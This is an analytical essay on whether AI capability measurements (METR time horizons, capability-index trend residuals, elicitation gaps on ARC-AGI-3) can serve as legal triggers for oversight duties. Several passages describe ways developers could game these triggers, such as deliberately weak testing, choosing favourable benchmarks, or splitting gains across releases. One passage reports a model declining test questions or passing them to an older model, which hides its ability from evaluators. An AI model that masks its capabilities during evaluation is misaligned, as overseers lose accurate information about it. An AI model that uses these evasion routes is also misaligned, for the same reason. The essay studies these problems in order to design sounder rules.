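The 95% interval comes from bootstrapping. The computer draws a new list of families at random from the old one, so that some families repeat and others drop out. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and the attempts at each task, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It therefore measures how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. It does not account for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

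### What the rule would do to real models

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results. METR estimated that the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a law set its threshold for an oversight duty at 40 hours, about a week of one person's work, the duty would apply to this model if the rule used the upper bound, but not if it used the estimate.

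The table compares it with four earlier models. The figures for the first three come from the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval | Upper bound ÷ estimate | Upper bound above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 | No |
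| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 3.4 | Yes |

The rule works sensibly up to a point. It exempts the models that METR could measure well and covers the two that it couldn't. But in the last two rows, Opus 4.6 has the lower estimate and the higher upper bound, so a threshold of 60 hours would put the apparently weaker model under the duty and exempt the stronger one. The developer of the weaker model would surely object, although the result is consistent with a rule that depends on uncertainty as well as ability.

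More seriously, the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The 40-hour threshold and the two upper bounds above it are therefore longer than any task the models attempted, and they depend on extending the curve past the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models, so a model's horizon could jump across that range with little real gain in ability. The curve may have another flat stretch, or a steep one, past 30 hours.

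### How far the analysis moves the answer

In March 2026, METR had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow and inflated the time horizons of recent models. It then checked how much its results depended on other choices it had made. Opus 4.6's result was the most sensitive to these choices because the model was closest to the limit of the task suite.

About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's own explanation, which is more troubling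 for a regulator, is that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems like these, and a few tasks can shift the result by 40%.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting it, and the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and about 2 on its 80% horizon. The version that best predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting gave all models' curves the same steepness. Its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is a little over eight hours, about a third below the published figure.

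The standard method can give a model a lower score for a strictly better record. In one experiment in the same analysis, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks force the standard curve to slope gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. A developer who fixed a model's careless mistakes might therefore lower its measured horizon while making it more capable.

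METR found that most of its alternatives stayed within the published interval, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone using the upper bound. An interval wide enough to cover a different choice of tasks will often, but not always, cover a different choice of curve. When Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend, the horizons of some models moved outside METR's intervals. Those were older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, far from any plausible threshold, so the finding has little bearing on current models, but it does show that a 95% interval can fail to account for an error in the method.

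Human completion times are the least certain input to the estimate. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because many of the tasks with the highest estimates will have been overestimated by chance. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

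*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, points the other way. When METR averages the human times, it leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widens the confidence intervals by 14%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The estimate for Mythos Preview could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours, before allowing for other sources of error.

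In the same reanalysis, the speed of progress was much more certain than its level. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. That result is important for forecasting, but a threshold depends on the level. Since 2023, horizons have doubled about every 131 days on METR's larger suite, so an error of 2.3 times equals about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress. A regulator using a badly calibrated suite might therefore impose the duty on the leading models five months too early or too late. That error matters, but it is much less alarming than a factor of 2.3 sounds.

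Requiring greater reliability, such as by using the 80% horizon, makes the uncertainty worse. METR (2026) explains in its notes on the method's limitations that the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement, and a change at one end of the curve shifts the other. Most of METR's alternative fits raise the 80% horizons of recent models, in some cases to double the published figure. Yet *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another statistical reanalysis, concludes that the published 80% figures are about ten times too high. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If a law mentioned an 80% horizon without defining it, people could disagree about its value by a factor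 of ten.

### When models outgrow the test

If a model passes all 30 attempts instead of failing them, the same calculation puts its true success rate at 90.5% or higher, and it may be 100%. The result gives a good lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. A test can rule out a capability only if the model fails enough of it.

This is why the upper-bound rule fails when a test is saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer shows how capable they are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Cotra blames this for the very wide interval around Opus 4.6. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left only five to show the limit of its ability.

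*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Solaiman, 2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Benchmarks put together by experts lasted longer. Keeping the test data secret made no difference, which is surprising because secrecy is the usual remedy. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 models were also becoming too capable for hacking benchmarks to measure, so the problem extends to a field that directly worries governments.

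Some of the lost information may be recoverable, because many tests record only a pass or a fail even when the task produces a quantity, such as how much faster the model made a program run. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored the published runs of eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best systems tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores separate them. In a rerun of another benchmark, models that tied on passes and failures differed more than tenfold in the underlying quantity. Graded scores would keep an old suite useful with little extra work, though they help less with dangers that are themselves all-or-nothing.

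The other remedy is to use longer tasks. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

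Those failures are valuable for the upper-bound rule because the old suite no longer produced any. But no program can decide whether an evaluation is useful, so the score depends on the opinions of METR's employees, and an auditor can't simply run it again. Cotra suspects that the idea of a time horizon starts to break down once tasks take several weeks, because people can split work of that length into smaller pieces. If models can too, one that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, and the difference between 80 hours and 800 would mean little. Cotra thinks splitting up the work probably won't succeed completely, but it might for a surprisingly wide range of software.

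### Fixing the test in advance

The upper bound is well defined once the tasks, the curve, the treatment of human times and the confidence level are fixed, but changing any of these can change the result. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper bound fell from 21 hours to 12 for Opus 4.5 and rose from 4.7 hours to 8 for GPT-5. Although neither model had changed, the new suite would have exempted Opus 4.5 from a duty with a 15-hour threshold and made GPT-5 subject to one with a 6-hour threshold.

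More tasks usually narrow an interval, as they did for Opus 4.5, but new tasks can also shift the whole interval. A regulator therefore has to specify the suite and the analysis before anyone tests the model, and change them only on announced dates. Otherwise a developer could ask for whichever version gave the lowest bound, and a hostile regulator could choose the one that gave the highest. But a fixed suite saturates as models improve. METR's larger suite appeared in January and was nearly saturated by February.

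Outsiders can easily check METR's arithmetic because it publishes its code and data, which made the reanalyses described above possible. The tasks are harder to audit because METR keeps most of them private so that developers can't train on them. Even knowing the topics may help developers too much. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, the suite had only 14 tasks in that range, all with public topics, so a company could have changed its result by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One reply to the post was that the general trend is supported by six years of results and by other datasets. That is a good defense of the trend, but an oversight trigger depends on each model's own result.

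A developer could also escape the duty by testing the model badly, because the bound can't detect a model held back on every task.

The remaining objection is that whether the duty applied would depend on how much the evaluator had spent on harder tasks. On a nearly saturated suite every strong model gets a wide interval, so the duty would apply to all of them, including any whose real ability stops just past the last task. Adding harder tasks is expensive. Timing four people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would need 4,800 hours of skilled work, more than two years for one person, even if every attempt succeeded. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite.

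A regulator could separate the two cases by setting a minimum amount of evidence, as the Basel rule on missing prices does. It could require a minimum number of tasks that the model consistently fails before anyone can cite the upper bound. Below that number, the official finding would be that the test is too easy to set an upper bound, and the remedy would be a harder test. If the minimum were ten long software tasks, for example, the test of Opus 4.6 would have fallen five short.

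## Benchmark scores that depart from the expected trend

A model's score can be accurate and still surprise testers. If the best models have been gaining about a point a month on some scale and a new one jumps six points above the last, anyone who expected steady progress has missed something about how the developer built it. A large enough surprise could set off an uncertainty trigger for oversight, even if nobody doubts the score.

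The surprise is a residual, which is the measured score minus the score that a stated trend predicted. Six points may be a lot on one scale and nothing on another, so a rule would divide the residual by the usual size of past misses:

standardised residual = (measured score − predicted score) ÷ usual miss

A score's departure from the trend can be compared with past departures by dividing it by their typical size. If the trend predicts 160, the model scores 166 and past scores typically missed the trend by 3 points, the ratio is 2. An oversight duty might begin when the ratio reaches 2, or when it reaches 3.

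A rule about "unexplained" jumps in benchmark scores needs to define the expected trend and list the explanations it accepts. More computing power is an obvious explanation to accept, since a developer who trains with ten times as much expects a better model. Accepting a new training method is more doubtful. Each new model differs from the old one in some way, so a rule that accepted any new method would leave hardly any jump unexplained.

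### How a capability index puts models on one scale

Any single benchmark eventually saturates, so a long trend needs a capability index. One way to build such an index is item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who had sat different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

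C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a computer adjusts them together until the formula reproduces the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to place two models on the same scale even if they had no benchmark in common.

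The formula determines only differences, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Epoch AI, whose index uses this method, set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. *Messier* (2026) built a scale from a separate collection of test results and compared its order with Epoch's for 74 models. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence for the ranking, but a rule about jumps depends on the size of the gaps between models, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

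A jump on one benchmark may mean little, because the size of the jump depends partly on the benchmark's steepness, α. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. Suppose a model improves from a quarter of a unit below a benchmark's difficulty to a quarter of a unit above it. Its score rises from 44% to 56% if α is 1, but from 27% to 73% if α is 4. The same improvement could therefore look like routine progress or a breakthrough, depending on the benchmark. An index corrects for this by estimating α for each benchmark.

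### Was Claude Fable 5.2 a surprise?

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch's index, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, said the score was higher than the trend would have predicted but was just one data point. Epoch AI had estimated in September 2026 that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

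The starting point for the residual is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which set a record of 154.0 on 18 November 2025, close to the line Epoch AI had fitted to earlier records. Fable 5.2 came out 356 days later. Records typically fall about 2.8 points from that line, judging by the fit statistics Epoch published with it. The table extends the trend from Gemini 3 Pro at three rates, each of which Epoch estimated for a different period.

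| Assumed trend | Predicted score | Residual | Residual ÷ usual miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (September 2026 estimate) | 167.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 15.5 points a year (April 2024 to December 2025) | 169.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 8.3 points a year (December 2021 to April 2024) | 162.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 |

If a duty applied whenever a model's score missed the trend by at least twice the usual amount, it would cover Fable 5.2 with a trend of 14 points a year but not with one of 15.5. The data don't show which rate is right, since Epoch's 90% interval for the 15.5-point estimate runs from 13 to 18. Nobody disputes the model's score in this example, so whether the duty applies depends entirely on which of two reasonable trend lines is used.

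The scores contain errors too. Gemini 3 Pro's interval is nearly seven points wide, so a five-point step fits inside the uncertainty about a single model. Comparing two models involves the errors of both. If both had intervals of that width and their errors were independent, their scores would have to differ by about 4.8 points for the difference to be significant at 95% confidence. The step from 169 to 174 barely exceeds that, and any smaller step could be noise. Two models that took the same tests probably share some of their errors, which would make smaller differences detectable. Epoch's new scoring method directly estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A law could base its cut-off on such a probability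 instead of a rule of thumb about point differences.

Scores can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points, three fewer than the November newsletter did. Epoch estimates all models' scores together, so new data can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. A three-point revision is as large as the usual gap between predicted and actual scores, so a rule based on these scores would have to name a dated version of the index.

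More computing power might explain the whole residual. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute inside three families of Meta's Llama models. Converted to Epoch's scale, their average implies that ten times the compute adds about 9 points and five times adds about 6.4. If the trend is 14 points a year and Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 with five times the compute that the trend assumes, the extra compute would account for the whole residual. But estimates for the three families range from 7 to 11 points for a tenfold increase, and the models predate today's heavy use of reinforcement learning. The regulator would also need the compute figure from the developer, so an uncertainty trigger that uses residuals still requires counting training operations.

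### Detecting a change of speed

A single model above the trend line may be an accident, but several in a row suggest that the trend itself has changed. Epoch tested for such a change using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, keeping only the 17 that had set a record on release. It compared one straight line through the records with two joined lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the join. The two lines fit best when joined at 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

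Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used criteria that penalise the extra complexity. Two lines still scored better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data were nearly six times as likely under two lines as under one. Progress probably did speed up, but when and by how much are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

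Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a separate line for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. That line rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, built from machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may not extend to laboratory biology or persuasion.

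Reasoning models are a plausible explanation for the steeper trend, but the timing does not fit neatly. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. Analysts could also offer this explanation only in hindsight, so a regulator who looked at the early signs in 2024 would have seen a steeper trend with no agreed reason for it.

A simulation by Ho and colleagues suggests that such a test would be unreliable as a legal trigger. Their similar test usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. By comparison, a sound bank model has a 10.8% chance of reaching the Basel penalty zone. Ho and colleagues recommend their test only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. On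 the real data, it measured a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under their cut-off of 2, so a law with that cut-off would have missed the best-documented acceleration in the field.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used a comparison of this kind in its safety evaluations. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the company's method, Anthropic keeps an internal capability index covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it split the trend at an earlier model and divided the slope after that model by the slope before it.

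| Trend split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three splits indicate faster progress, but the ratio of 4.28 is fragile. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the later slope depends mostly on one score and one date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope would have been about half as steep. The score was also less certain than usual because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model.

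Anthropic accepted that the trend had steepened and attributed the gains to human research. It wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the staff who had made the advances said in interviews that the models of the time had given them no significant help. The company kept the technical details secret but gave outside reviewers more information. Outside analysts suspected a larger or better pretraining run, which might make the jump a one-off, and noted that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. This is consistent with a one-off jump but doesn't prove it, because Opus 4.7 was probably a smaller model.

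Anthropic's explanation may well be right, but it would still be a poor reason to lift an oversight duty. Knowing that people made the discovery doesn't help anyone judge what the model can do with it, and the public could not check the interviews. A stricter rule would accept an explanation only if someone could have used it to predict the size of the jump beforehand, at least roughly, as they can with a published formula for computing power. The Mythos Preview jump would have counted as unexplained under that rule.

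The regulator also has to decide how often to update the trend. If it had fixed the line at 8.3 points a year in April 2024 while records rose by 15.5 points a year, the gap would have passed twice the usual miss in about nine months, and nearly every record-setting model after that would have triggered the duty. If it instead re-estimates the line after each release, a lasting acceleration soon becomes part of the trend and stops triggering the duty. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted in early December that Anthropic had disclosed an internal model scoring 186.3 on its own index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A reader replied that this was on trend, given the pace of the latest Opus models. At the rate Anthropic measured before Mythos Preview, those seven points would have taken more than five months.

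A compromise is for the regulator to update the trend line once a year, on a fixed date, and publish the old line beside the new one. The test applied to each model would then be predictable, and anyone could see how much the regulator had raised the rate of progress it considers normal.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers were debating unexpected jumps in benchmark scores long before anyone proposed to regulate such jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply past a certain size.

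*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring produced many of these jumps. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a perfect answer is p^10. As p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, that chance goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. The skill improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When GPT-3 received partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly with model size. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

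Later work partly supported each side. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tasks on which models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same practice on a type of task before testing. The sudden jumps faded as the models practised more, which showed that some of the apparent leaps had come from differences in familiarity with the type of question.

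When benchmark results can trigger oversight duties, evaluators should record partial credit as well as complete successes, as the work of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggests. If the success rate per step had been rising steadily, a regulator could have predicted a sudden jump in complete answers and shouldn't treat it as unexplained. The jump may still be dangerous, so a capability threshold should still be based on the all-or-nothing score.

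Pretraining loss was long the smoothest measure available, which made it an attractive baseline, but it has recently begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on text from its own code, so the speed-up may be smaller for other kinds of text. Loss also can't serve as the only baseline because, as Kaplan points out, it leaves out whatever a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

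A capability index can hide a sudden gain in one skill. Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks, so a jump on one of them barely moves the total. The total also hides broader differences between skills. Lee reported that Astra led the overall index while scoring 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. If a model today improved at a dangerous skill as suddenly as GPT-3 did at arithmetic, its overall score might stay on trend.

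Comparing a model's score on each benchmark with the score its overall capability predicts can reveal unexpected strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected at fixing software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than expected at identifying where a photograph was taken. But more comparisons produce more false alarms. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, an ordinary model has a 2.3% chance of beating its predicted score by more than two standard deviations on any one benchmark, so 41 benchmarks would produce almost one false alarm per model. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the rate falls to about one false alarm for every 18 models. The true rate may be higher, because three of the four statistical tests that Ho and colleagues ran on residuals from their capability trend rejected the bell curve.

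### False jumps and hidden ones

Leaked test questions create false jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a 200-question benchmark without any leak, but its training data includes 40 of the questions with their answers. It gets those 40 right from memory and 60% of the other 160, for a score of 68%. The extra eight points reflect no new ability. An index that combines several benchmarks dilutes the error if only one has leaked, but popular benchmarks may leak together.

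Ho and colleagues looked for a milder version of this problem, in which developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated capability twice, once from recent benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported publicly and once from recent benchmarks that none had. Estimates from the advertised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 points on Epoch's scale. The difference could be due to chance, since random splits of the benchmarks often produced one as large. But with only about ten benchmarks in each group, the comparison would probably have detected only a large effect. Epoch has seen some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively.

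A genuine rise in benchmark scores can also overstate what a model does in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Hiding a real jump may be easier than faking one. If the rule compares each model with the developer's previous release, a developer can stay under a 5-point limit by splitting a 12-point gain into three releases of 4 points each. Measuring every model against the same dated trend line prevents this, because small departures from the trend then add up. A developer can still reduce the residual by delaying its announcement. If the trend rises 14 points a year, a three-month delay reduces the residual by 3.5 points, and the developer can use the model internally in the meantime. The rule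 should therefore date a model from the end of its training and cover models that the developer keeps for itself.

A developer can also influence the result by choosing the benchmarks. Epoch requires only four scores before it rates a model, so a developer could publish the four least surprising. Epoch reduces this risk by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Its code is public, so an auditor can recalculate the index and see how much each benchmark contributes. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Anthropic's index, because it is built mostly from private tests.

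Safeguards can hide ability as well. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 declined some test questions or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such substitutions on roughly 8% of its tasks. Counting each substitution as a failure would cap the score at about 92%, while accepting the substitute answers would measure a mixture of two models. Either choice could make a model that exceeds the expected trend appear to follow it, and the missing answers would tend to be on dangerous subjects.

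## The gap between recorded scores and what a model can be brought to do

Safeguards are only one reason why a recorded score can fall short of what a model could do. The testers may have worded the task badly, left out a tool or stopped too soon. The elicitation gap measures the shortfall from all such causes together:

elicitation gap = best reachable score − recorded score

Testing can usually establish only a lower limit on the gap between a model's recorded score and the best score it could reach. If a second team works harder and raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, the gap was at least 15 points, but a third team might reach 70%. If the second team finds no improvement, either the first team did its job well or both teams missed the same method. If a model reaches 100%, its gap on that test is known exactly, but the test can no longer measure further improvement.

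An uncertainty trigger could still use the lower limit on the gap. For example, a duty might begin when someone shows that the gap is at least 10 points, because a test that understated the model's ability by that much may have understated it by more.

### Where the extra performance comes from

The easiest way to narrow this gap is to change the prompt. A model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail another, so *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing practice from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends asking each question in several ways. It also recommends distinguishing safety refusals from real inability. Developers often do this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing.

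Tools and scaffolding can matter far more. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its notes. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no stated rules (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model wrote a sixth as much text, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

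*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With this harness, the same GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the same public games, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. OpenAI had found less than a third of the available gain.

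Part of that result came from repeated attempts. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with the model set to reason for longer, and kept the higher score. Repeated attempts help if someone can tell which one worked, but keeping the higher score also inflates results through luck. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the better of two runs with the same settings is on average 2.8 points above the model's average score. Testers should therefore choose their best setup on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another.

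More computing time helps even within a single attempt, because the model can reason for longer before it acts. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

Further training on similar tasks changes the model itself. This matters most when outsiders can also train the model because the developer has published the weights, sells a fine-tuning service or has had the weights stolen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open-weight Chinese model. The entry ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access and scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. One selected entry used weights trained by reinforcement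 learning on records of earlier play, though never on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in designing, training and running the model, rather than to any single component. A tester who tried each improvement separately could easily miss most of the gain.

Training also makes the gap harder to define, because a model that succeeds after training on ten worked examples probably had the ability already, but if it needs a million, the testers have arguably built a new model. A legal definition of the gap needs to limit how much training counts as elicitation, and that limit should depend on how much training a thief or a customer could afford.

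### The same models under two setups

By November 2026, ARC Prize was reporting scores under two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July.

The score compares the number of moves a model needs on each level with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game in no more moves than that human baseline.

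| Model | Standard | Adapter | Known gap (points) | Share of the missing score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | Nearly 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 | 95% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results. Fable's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which doesn't name the harness. The score is probably an adapter score, since the list shows the adapter figure for the other three models.

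On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard setup but trails it by 2 with the adapter. This reversal matters because developers sometimes clear a new model by comparing it with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a model that scores consistently lower than one already judged safe needs no harder test. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but suppose a hacking test showed the same reversal and a regulator had already cleared Fable. Astra would score lower than Fable on the standard setup and might pass by comparison, even though it would be the stronger model for anyone who used it with the adapter.

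The size of the gap depends on the scale as well. If a duty applied whenever the gap exceeded 20 points, it would cover every model in the table except Fable. Fable could not have exceeded that limit, because its recorded score was only 18.8 points below the maximum. The four models look much more alike when the gap is measured as the share of the missing score that the adapter recovered. A rule based on percentage points would be least likely to impose a duty on the models with the highest recorded scores, which are often the ones a regulator cares about most.

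OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which setup gives the proper score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. OpenAI had argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. Even the standard setup may not have been neutral, since part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

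ARC Prize has a good case when the aim is to rank models, but OpenAI's argument is stronger for oversight, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. Customers could also retain GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning just by passing along the identifier of its previous response. Frontier Model Forum asks for both "proper elicitation" and "consistent testing protocols across models", and ARC-AGI-3 shows that the two can conflict. A regulator could ask for two scores, one from a common setup for comparison and one from the best setup anyone has found for that model.

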